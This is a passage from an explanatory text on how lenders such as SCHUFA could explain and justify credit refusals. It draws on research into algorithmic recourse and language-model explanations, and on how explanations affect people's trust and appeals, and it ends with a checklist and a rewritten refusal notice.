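vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) collects complaints that people brought to Germany's consumer advice centres in the first months. Vzbv is the federation of those centres. Some people's ratings had fallen from "outstanding" to "acceptable" although nothing in their finances had changed. One man had more than €300,000 available and no debts, but scored 695. Others asked SCHUFA which factors had caused the fall and received only a general description of the method, or no reply.

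These cases come from people who complained, and vzbv selected particularly striking ones. It states that they do not show how common such problems are. According to SCHUFA's own figures, reported by PwC Legal, 83% of people stayed in the same class, 9% rose and 8% fell. If these shares apply to all 68 million people on file, about 5.4 million fell, so even a small proportion of dissatisfied people could produce many complaints.

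The published points explain some of the results people complained about. The man with €300,000 got no points for his savings because none of the 12 criteria measures savings. But the points can't explain why anyone's score fell in March, because that would take both formulas and SCHUFA has published only the new one. It could have avoided some of the confusion by sending a comparison of the two calculations to each person whose class fell.

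Other complaints are about the criteria themselves. One person asked what his flat had to do with his finances. A 22-year-old objected that his short history counted as a risk. He already understands the arithmetic, so explaining it will not satisfy him. Blasek welcomed the removal of a person's age and address from the criteria, but the length of bank contracts still partly depends on age. A 22-year-old who opened a first account with an overdraft at 18 can have at most 23 of the 69 points for this criterion.

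### Scores that people still cannot see

A published formula explains a refusal only if the company that refused used it. According to PwC Legal, only about a quarter of the companies that had bought SCHUFA's industry scores had switched to the new score by March 2026. The old and new scores both remain available until the end of 2028, so a person may correctly calculate her new score as 798 while her bank uses an old one.

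SCHUFA also sells a separate mortgage score. *Bericht*, a September 2026 news report on research by the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the broadcaster NDR, says it is used about 300 times a week, compared with 300,000 for the new score. People couldn't see the mortgage score in SCHUFA's app. The company promised to add it with all its criteria once it matters to consumers in the mortgage market, and said it had never claimed to have only one score. Hampel and Heck, in *Was die Schufa lieber nicht erzählt*, point out that SCHUFA's press release in March began with the words "one score".

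The mortgage score affects few people so far, although a mortgage is usually the largest loan a person requests. The problem extends beyond mortgages, because some large customers can buy further information about a person's creditworthiness, and SCHUFA says it doesn't know how they use this information. Someone who has been refused should ask the company which score it received and what else it considered before spending time on the points.

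### What the formula does not show about area Z

Suppose the lender in the running example publishes its original formula. Everyone can now see that it deducts 30 points for living in area Z without a regular income. Whether the deduction is justified depends on three things outside the formula.

The lender's training data might include only 12 borrowers from area Z with no regular income and no earlier default. If four of them failed to repay, the failure rate is 33%, compared with 15% (60 of 400) for similar borrowers outside the area. But with only 12 people, the true rate in area Z could plausibly be anywhere between 10% and 65%, so there may be no difference. The data also cover only people who got a loan. If the lender now refuses everyone in this group, it will never collect the evidence that could correct the deduction.

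The **target** is the outcome the model learned to predict. "Failed to repay" could mean that the lender lost money, or that one payment was 30 days late. If people with irregular earnings in area Z often pay late but in full, the deduction would appear when the target is late payment and might disappear when it is lost money.

**The choice of features.** Without the address, the lender would approve everyone who has no default. With the shares used earlier, this would change the decision for 4.5% of applicants. If a third of this group failed to repay, approving them would be correct twice as often as refusing them, and the model's overall accuracy would rise by 1.5 percentage points. The lender might still refuse them, because one unpaid loan can cost more than several repaid ones earn. That is a business decision about acceptable losses, which appears in the formula as a number of points.

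SCHUFA's published reasons leave similar gaps. It says length of time at an address matters because "the statistics" show that people who moved recently are more likely to get into payment difficulties, but it doesn't give the rates. Blasek asks whether an appeal to "our statistics" simply leads from one black box into the next. For real estate loans, SCHUFA adds that banks check borrowers especially carefully and that these borrowers usually have stable finances. This is more helpful because readers can judge whether it makes sense.

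### Explaining a rule and justifying it

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas separated these two problems in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). A model is inscrutable if people can't follow its rule. It is non-intuitive if they can follow the rule but can't see why it makes sense. SCHUFA's points table largely solves the first problem for the new score, and the man who asked about his flat raised the second.

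Selbst and Barocas warned against judging a rule by whether it seems reasonable. A feature may predict repayment well even if it looks odd, and familiar features may conceal discrimination. They wanted developers to document how they built the model, including the options they considered and why they rejected some, so that others could judge whether those choices were defensible.

Because the developer writes the documents, a lender that wants to keep its postcode rule can record a respectable reason for every step, and an applicant can't test those reasons. The documents are more useful if the lender writes and dates them before it knows the results, and if a regulator can rerun the main comparisons on the data. They also don't cover individual applicants, so they can't replace a letter that gives an applicant her own score and deductions.

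Górski argues that the right to an explanation in the EU's Consumer Credit Directive should entitle applicants to a legal justification, with the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them to the decision. He compares the lender to a judge, who isn't expected to describe which neurons fired but can't simply write that an expert decided the case. In his view, a bank that relies on an agency's score should meet the same standard.

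He draws on guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, under which the provider should state which categories of data it used, why they are relevant, how it built the profile (including any statistics used), and how it used the profile for the decision. For a credit assessment, Article 18(3) of the directive also requires relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The lender would have to show that living in area Z is such a circumstance, which is much harder than showing that the formula deducts 30 points for it.

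But Górski goes too far when he concludes that formulas and numerical weights are of no use to consumers. The tenant needed only addition to learn that she had lost 63 points by moving. Several people in vzbv's report asked for this kind of information.

Górski separates the justification from the way the model reached its result, which also carries a serious risk. The lender could write that the applicant has a default, that its terms exclude people with defaults, and that it therefore refused her. If its terms do say this, the letter's facts are true, its rule is valid and its argument is logical, but it omits the postcode. Górski concedes that language models can invent facts as well as produce convincing justifications, and he suggests adding a layer of logical rules to support them. A rule that checks only whether the stated reason is valid would still pass this letter. The justification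 therefore has to cover every deduction the model made, so someone must first establish what those deductions were.

### Documents that would fill the gap

The table lists what the lender would need to produce to justify the 30 points.

| Open question | Document | What it should contain | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did earlier borrowers in area Z repay less often? | Description of the training data | Numbers of borrowers and failures by area and income, with dates and sources | Everyone sees the counts; an authority sees the records |
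| What does the model predict? | Definition of the target | What counts as failing to repay, and over what period | Everyone |
| Why does it use the address? | Record of feature choices | Accuracy and expected losses with and without the address, and the alternatives tried | An authority or court expert; a summary for the applicant |
| Does the deduction still fit? | Validation report | Predicted and actual repayment for recent borrowers, by area | An authority; a summary for everyone |
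| Is the address a lawful and relevant factor? | Written justification | The argument under Article 18(3), covering each deduction | The applicant |
| Did the lender use this model for her? | Decision record | Model version, date, score and any other information considered | The applicant |

Most of this doesn't require publishing anyone's file. The French benefits fund Cnaf, for example, could add a description of its training data to the code it has already published. WNOZ's *Schufa speichert historische Daten von Verbrauchern* reports that SCHUFA keeps historical payment data up to ten years old, and that its spokesman called 68 million a realistic figure for the number of people covered. The company says it uses the data only to test and check scoring methods. Consumer advocates doubt that its customers would stick to that purpose, and data protection proceedings are under way. If SCHUFA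 may keep the data, it could use them to test its criteria and publish the default rate for each step of each criterion, for example for people who moved in the past seven months and for people who have stayed at the same address for 20 years.

Counts for very small groups can identify individuals, so a lender may have to withhold them from the public, but it should still show them to an authority. If a group is so small that publishing its repayment rate could identify someone, it is probably also too small to justify deducting 30 points.

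## Checking that the person can act on the decision or contest it

A refused applicant can use a notice to change something about herself and apply again, or to argue that the lender was wrong to refuse her. The letter about the default helps with neither. If she clears the default and reapplies, she scores 30 and the lender refuses her again. She also can't contest the use of her postcode, because the letter doesn't mention it.

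| What she wants to do | What the notice has to tell her |
|---|---|
| Get the loan next time | Which changes together lead to approval, whether she can make them, and how long they will keep working |
| Correct a mistake in her file | Every fact the lender used about her, and where it came from |
| Show that the lender misapplied its own rule | Her score, the pass mark and each deduction |
| Show that the rule is unfair | That her address counts, how it combines with income, how the lender treats similar people elsewhere, and why |

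The last three rows are ways of contesting the decision, and all of them need the postcode, even when the problem is a simple mistake. For example, the default might belong to someone with the same name, and the lender might also have wrongly placed her street in area Z. Her correct score would then be 60, and she should have the loan. The letter gives her a reason to check the default but not her address, so she corrects only the default, reaches 30 points and is still refused.

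Advice that works can still hide the role of the applicant's postcode, as the counterfactual about income did. It also presents the lender's rule as something she has to adapt to.

### Changes that a person can make

Recourse is a change the person can make that leads to a different decision. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) argues that researchers should study recourse formally. It separates actionable features, such as income or the number of credit cards, from immutable ones, such as age. Some features can change in only one direction. For example, a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one.

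Their method searches for the cheapest change a that turns the applicant's record x into one that the model f approves:

min cost(a; x), such that f(x + a) = approve and a is in A(x)

A(x) is the set of changes open to her. If the search finds a change that works, no easier one does. If it finds none, this proves that no change open to her will lead to approval. The counterfactual methods described earlier may propose an impossible change, and when they find nothing, a workable change may still exist. In the experiments by Ustun and colleagues, a standard solver took less than 0.1 seconds to find a change or prove that none would work. However, their method covers only linear models, which add up weighted features, and models that can be rewritten in that form.

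The small credit model is not linear, because it multiplies income by area, but the points table that could replace it is linear and makes the same decisions. Ustun and colleagues use the term "flipset" for a list of changes that would reverse a decision, and suggest including one in United States refusal notices. The refused applicant's flipset would contain the two counterfactuals found earlier, which are to clear the default and have a regular income, or to clear the default and move out of area Z. If the default stays on her file for three years whatever she does, she cannot clear it in that time and has no recourse. The notice should then tell her so, so that she does not move house in the hope of changing the decision.

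A readable model can also leave people in this position, and the pass mark can be the reason. If the lender approved scores of 40 or more, the refused applicant could get the loan by finding a regular income, even with the default on record. Recourse can also be possible in theory but unrealistic, as when a model would approve someone if she raised her income from $50,000 to $1 million.

This is why the difficulty of a change matters. Ustun and colleagues measure it in percentiles, so raising an income from the 40th to the 60th percentile counts as harder than raising it to the 45th. This works for comparing how hard it is for different groups to change a model's decision, but less well for choosing one person's advice. Percentiles don't show that she looks after a parent in area Z, so she should be the one to choose between the two options.

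### Side effects and models that change

Changing one fact about a person often changes others. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera showed in 2021 that advice which ignores this can set a higher target than necessary. In their example, a bank approves people whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. A customer earns $75,000 and has $25,000 saved. If his savings stayed the same, he would need a salary of $100,000. But he saves 30% of any extra pay, so a raise to $85,000 would also bring his savings to $28,000, which is enough for approval.

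Following the advice can also have harmful side effects. The refused applicant might find it harder to get regular work after moving out of area Z. The tenant in the SCHUFA example lost 63 points by moving, so a lender that advised an applicant to move, and also checked such a score, might then refuse them because they moved.

The model may also change before she reapplies. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) describes people who make the suggested changes, often with great effort, and are still rejected because the training data, the model or the pool of applicants has shifted. The problem is worst where places are limited, as with jobs. If several people follow the same advice and a stronger newcomer applies, one of them will be rejected even though the advice was correct when they received it. The paper proposes training a system to give advice that stays valid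 for a chosen period.

Advice can itself cause the model to change. If many people leave area Z because the lender's letters suggest it, the address will predict repayment less well, and the lender's next model may rely on something else. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) therefore requires the updated model to accept anyone who follows the advice and whom the old model would then have accepted, however much of the new data comes from people who followed it.

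If the first lender adopts the second lender's formula, which deducts 30 points from everyone without a regular income, an applicant who has cleared her default and moved scores 30 and is refused. One who has cleared her default and found regular work scores 60. Advice about something that helps people repay seems more likely to remain useful after an update than advice about an address.

A lender can also take on part of the risk that a new model will invalidate its advice. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) proposes that the institution choose, from models that predict about equally well, one that keeps its earlier advice valid. This doesn't commit other lenders to honoring the advice. A cruder solution is to give the advice an expiry date and keep the old model until then for people who reapply.

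### True reasons followed by a second refusal

In the study of benefit rules and language models described earlier, Arunkumar found that many explanations that gave a true reason would still leave people refused again. This was so even though the models had the rules and nothing changed between the refusal and the new application.

Besides the three sets of benefit rules, the study covered four sets that control access to computer systems. Arunkumar drew a total of 420 refusals from the seven sets, half with a single reason and half with at least two. Of the 20 language models, 11 were small open models, four were larger open models and five were commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The larger open models and the commercial models explained only the refusals that had at least two reasons. Each model answered every prompt five times, and the standard prompt asked for two to four sentences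 for an audit log.

To check an explanation, a program tried every possible combination of values for the facts the explanation cited, while keeping all other facts the same. It also kept the request the same, because telling a student to apply for a different grant doesn't help if they want this one. The explanation passed if any combination led to approval. Arunkumar calls this property recourse validity.

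An explanation passes the test if and only if the changeable facts it cites include at least one from every independent reason for the decision. For the refused loan applicant, a letter that cites only the default fails. A letter that cites the default and her income passes, even though it leaves out the postcode. In the study, 23% of the explanations that passed were incomplete, so although the test is good for checking advice, it is a poor way to check whether someone can contest a decision.

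For refusals with several reasons, the results under the standard prompt were:

| Language models | Explanations that passed, by model |
|---|---|
| Small open models (8 to 21 billion parameters) | 23–70% |
| Larger open models (27 to 32 billion) | 44–97% |
| Commercial models | 92–99% |

Letting four of the open models reason before answering raised their rates from 40–77% to 89–99%. But every group of models did worse as the number of independent reasons increased. With four or more, the small models averaged 12% and the commercial ones 84%.

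Naming a true reason made almost no difference to whether an explanation passed. Of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37% would have left the person refused even if they had acted on the explanation. In six of the seven systems, at least 95% of the refusals that had several reasons would have stood if the person had addressed only one of them.

The test also passes explanations that cite the right facts but suggest the wrong change. Arunkumar asked three of the small models to tell people exactly what would need to change, then ran the rules with those changes. Between 81% and 86% of the explanations proposed a usable change, but only 17% to 21% led to approval.

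Asking the models to name every rule behind the refusal worked better, raising the pass rate of all 14 weaker open models by 14 to 61 percentage points. When three models received a list of all the reasons, calculated from the rules, they averaged 95%.

The official commentary on United States credit law advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, but in Arunkumar's refusals with four or more reasons, people had to change 4.5 facts on average. A lender that stops at four should at least say that there are others. A short letter may be enough for someone with only one problem. Arunkumar cites 2025 user studies by Upadhyay and colleagues in which, when a refusal had a single reason, stating it helped people get approved as often as counterfactuals did.

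A language model can check letters if the lender asks it whether acting on the explanation would work. Given one explanation that passed and one that failed, GPT-6 Luna rated the better one higher 97% of the time when asked this question. When asked whether the reasons were correct, it did so only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Qwen3.8-27B, a weaker checker, reached only 67% on whether acting on the explanation would work, so a lender should first try its checker on cases with known answers.

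Some people can do nothing to reverse a refusal. With facts such as citizenship held fixed, 45% to 86% of the refusals with several reasons, depending on the benefit, could not have been reversed by changing other facts. These figures weight every possible combination of facts equally, so they are not rates for real claimants. The study did not measure whether such people would learn from the models that no change can help.

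### Explanations make people less likely to appeal

How an explanation makes people feel also affects whether they contest a decision. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports an experiment, run with Trinity College Dublin, in which 859 UK adults imagined losing in court after a judge had used AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. On seven-point scales, cognitive trust (confidence that the process was reliable) was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Affective (emotional) trust was 2.72 without an explanation and 3.60 with one. Intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

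The researchers welcome this as a way to strengthen legitimacy. That is reasonable if the decision is right and the explanation is true, because it spares people a hopeless appeal. If the decision is wrong, the same effect leaves the mistake in place. The experiment compared explained decisions with unexplained ones. It did not compare true explanations with false ones, and participants had no model to check. Feeling treated with respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, and a lender can write a misleading letter as respectfully as an accurate one.

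Other experiments find that giving reasons makes decisions seem fairer. In *Rejected by an AI?*, people rated the fairness of the process behind a job rejection at 1.70 when an AI gave no explanation and 2.10 when it gave one, about the same as the 2.12 for a human who gave none. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) found the same effect for public decisions, with 4,250 participants. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia) narrowed the perceived fairness gap between AI and human judges by making the AI's decisions easier to interpret, and also by giving people a hearing, which has the advantage that it can change the result.

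People may agree to a request or trust a system even when the reason they are given is no good. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. With five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a bare request, 94% agreed when the person was in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was the empty "because I have to make copies". With 20 pages, the empty reason worked no better than none. The parallel with a loan decision is loose, because a loan matters more than a place in a queue. But in a 2019 study with only 30 participants, Malin Eiband and colleagues tried empty explanations in a program that recommends meals, and people seemed to trust it about as much as when the explanations were real.

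Misleading explanations are closer to the letter about the default. In 2020 Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani built a bail model that used race and gender, and explained it with rules that left both out. The explanations matched the model's predictions well, and participants who knew the field became much more willing to trust the model. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of predictive policing, found that one type of explanation raised people's trust in its first experiment, but that no type helped people, including experts, tell when trust was deserved. The paper suggests that explanations may have given people a false sense of understanding.

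Most of these people were imagining a decision or had little to lose, and people who intend to appeal may not do so. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI affected people whose own cases had gone through an AI-assisted process in the UK justice system. The closest evidence from real cases comes from Dutch criminal courts. In *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background*, defendants who felt fairly treated trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the outcome. This is a correlation, and no AI was involved, but it suggests that the effect on appeals also occurs in real cases.

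A lender could check whether its letters are good by counting how many people followed their advice and then got the loan. It could also give test readers a notice with a wrong address and see how many object. It shouldn't treat a fall in complaints as proof that the letters are good.

### A checklist for the notice

1. Give the decision, the score and the pass mark.
2. List every fact the model used about the person, with its source.
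3. Give every deduction, and show a joint deduction as one item that names all its parts.
4. Cover every independent reason, or say that there are more.
5. Run each suggested change through the model before sending the notice. Include obvious changes that would not be enough.
6. Say which facts the person cannot change for now. If nothing would work, say that.
7. Put a date on the advice and keep to it.
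8. Explain why the model uses any fact with no obvious link to the decision. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people need to know a system's purpose and the values behind it as well as how it weighs features.
9. Keep contesting separate from reapplying, and name someone with the power to change the decision.

### The refused applicant's notice, rewritten

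The dates, the debt and the repayment figures in this notice are invented.

> **Your loan application of 30 November 2026**
>
> Our software refused your application. You scored 10 points, and we approve scores of 50 or more.
>
> **The facts we used**
>
> - You have no regular income. This comes from your application form.
> - You have a recorded default, an unpaid phone bill of €180 from March 2024. This comes from a credit agency, whose report we enclose.
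> - You live in area Z. We worked this out from your postcode.
>
> **How we scored you**
>
> Everyone starts with 60 points. We took off 20 for the default and another 30 because you live in area Z and have no regular income. We take off these 30 points only when both are true.
>
> **Why your address counts**
>
> We looked at earlier borrowers with no regular income and no default. In area Z, 4 out of 12 failed to repay, compared with 60 out of 400 elsewhere. Twelve people is a small number, and you can ask us to reconsider using your address.
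>
> **If you want to apply again**
>
> - If only the default is deleted, you will score 30 and we will refuse you.
> - If you only gain a regular income, or only move out of area Z, you will score 40 and we will refuse you.
> - If the default is deleted and you have a regular income, you will score 60 and we will approve you.
> - If the default is deleted and you live outside area Z, you will score 60 and we will approve you. We include this to show how your address counted, not to advise you to move.
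>
> The credit agency will delete the default on 31 March 2027. We cannot approve you before then unless the record is wrong. We will use these rules for any new application you make until 30 September 2027.
>
> **If you think we are wrong**
>
> You can ask for a review without changing anything. You have until 31 January 2027 to tell us if any of these facts is wrong, or if you think we should not have used it. Our reviews officer will read what you send, can change the decision, and will reply with reasons within a month. You can also complain to the data protection authority or go to court.
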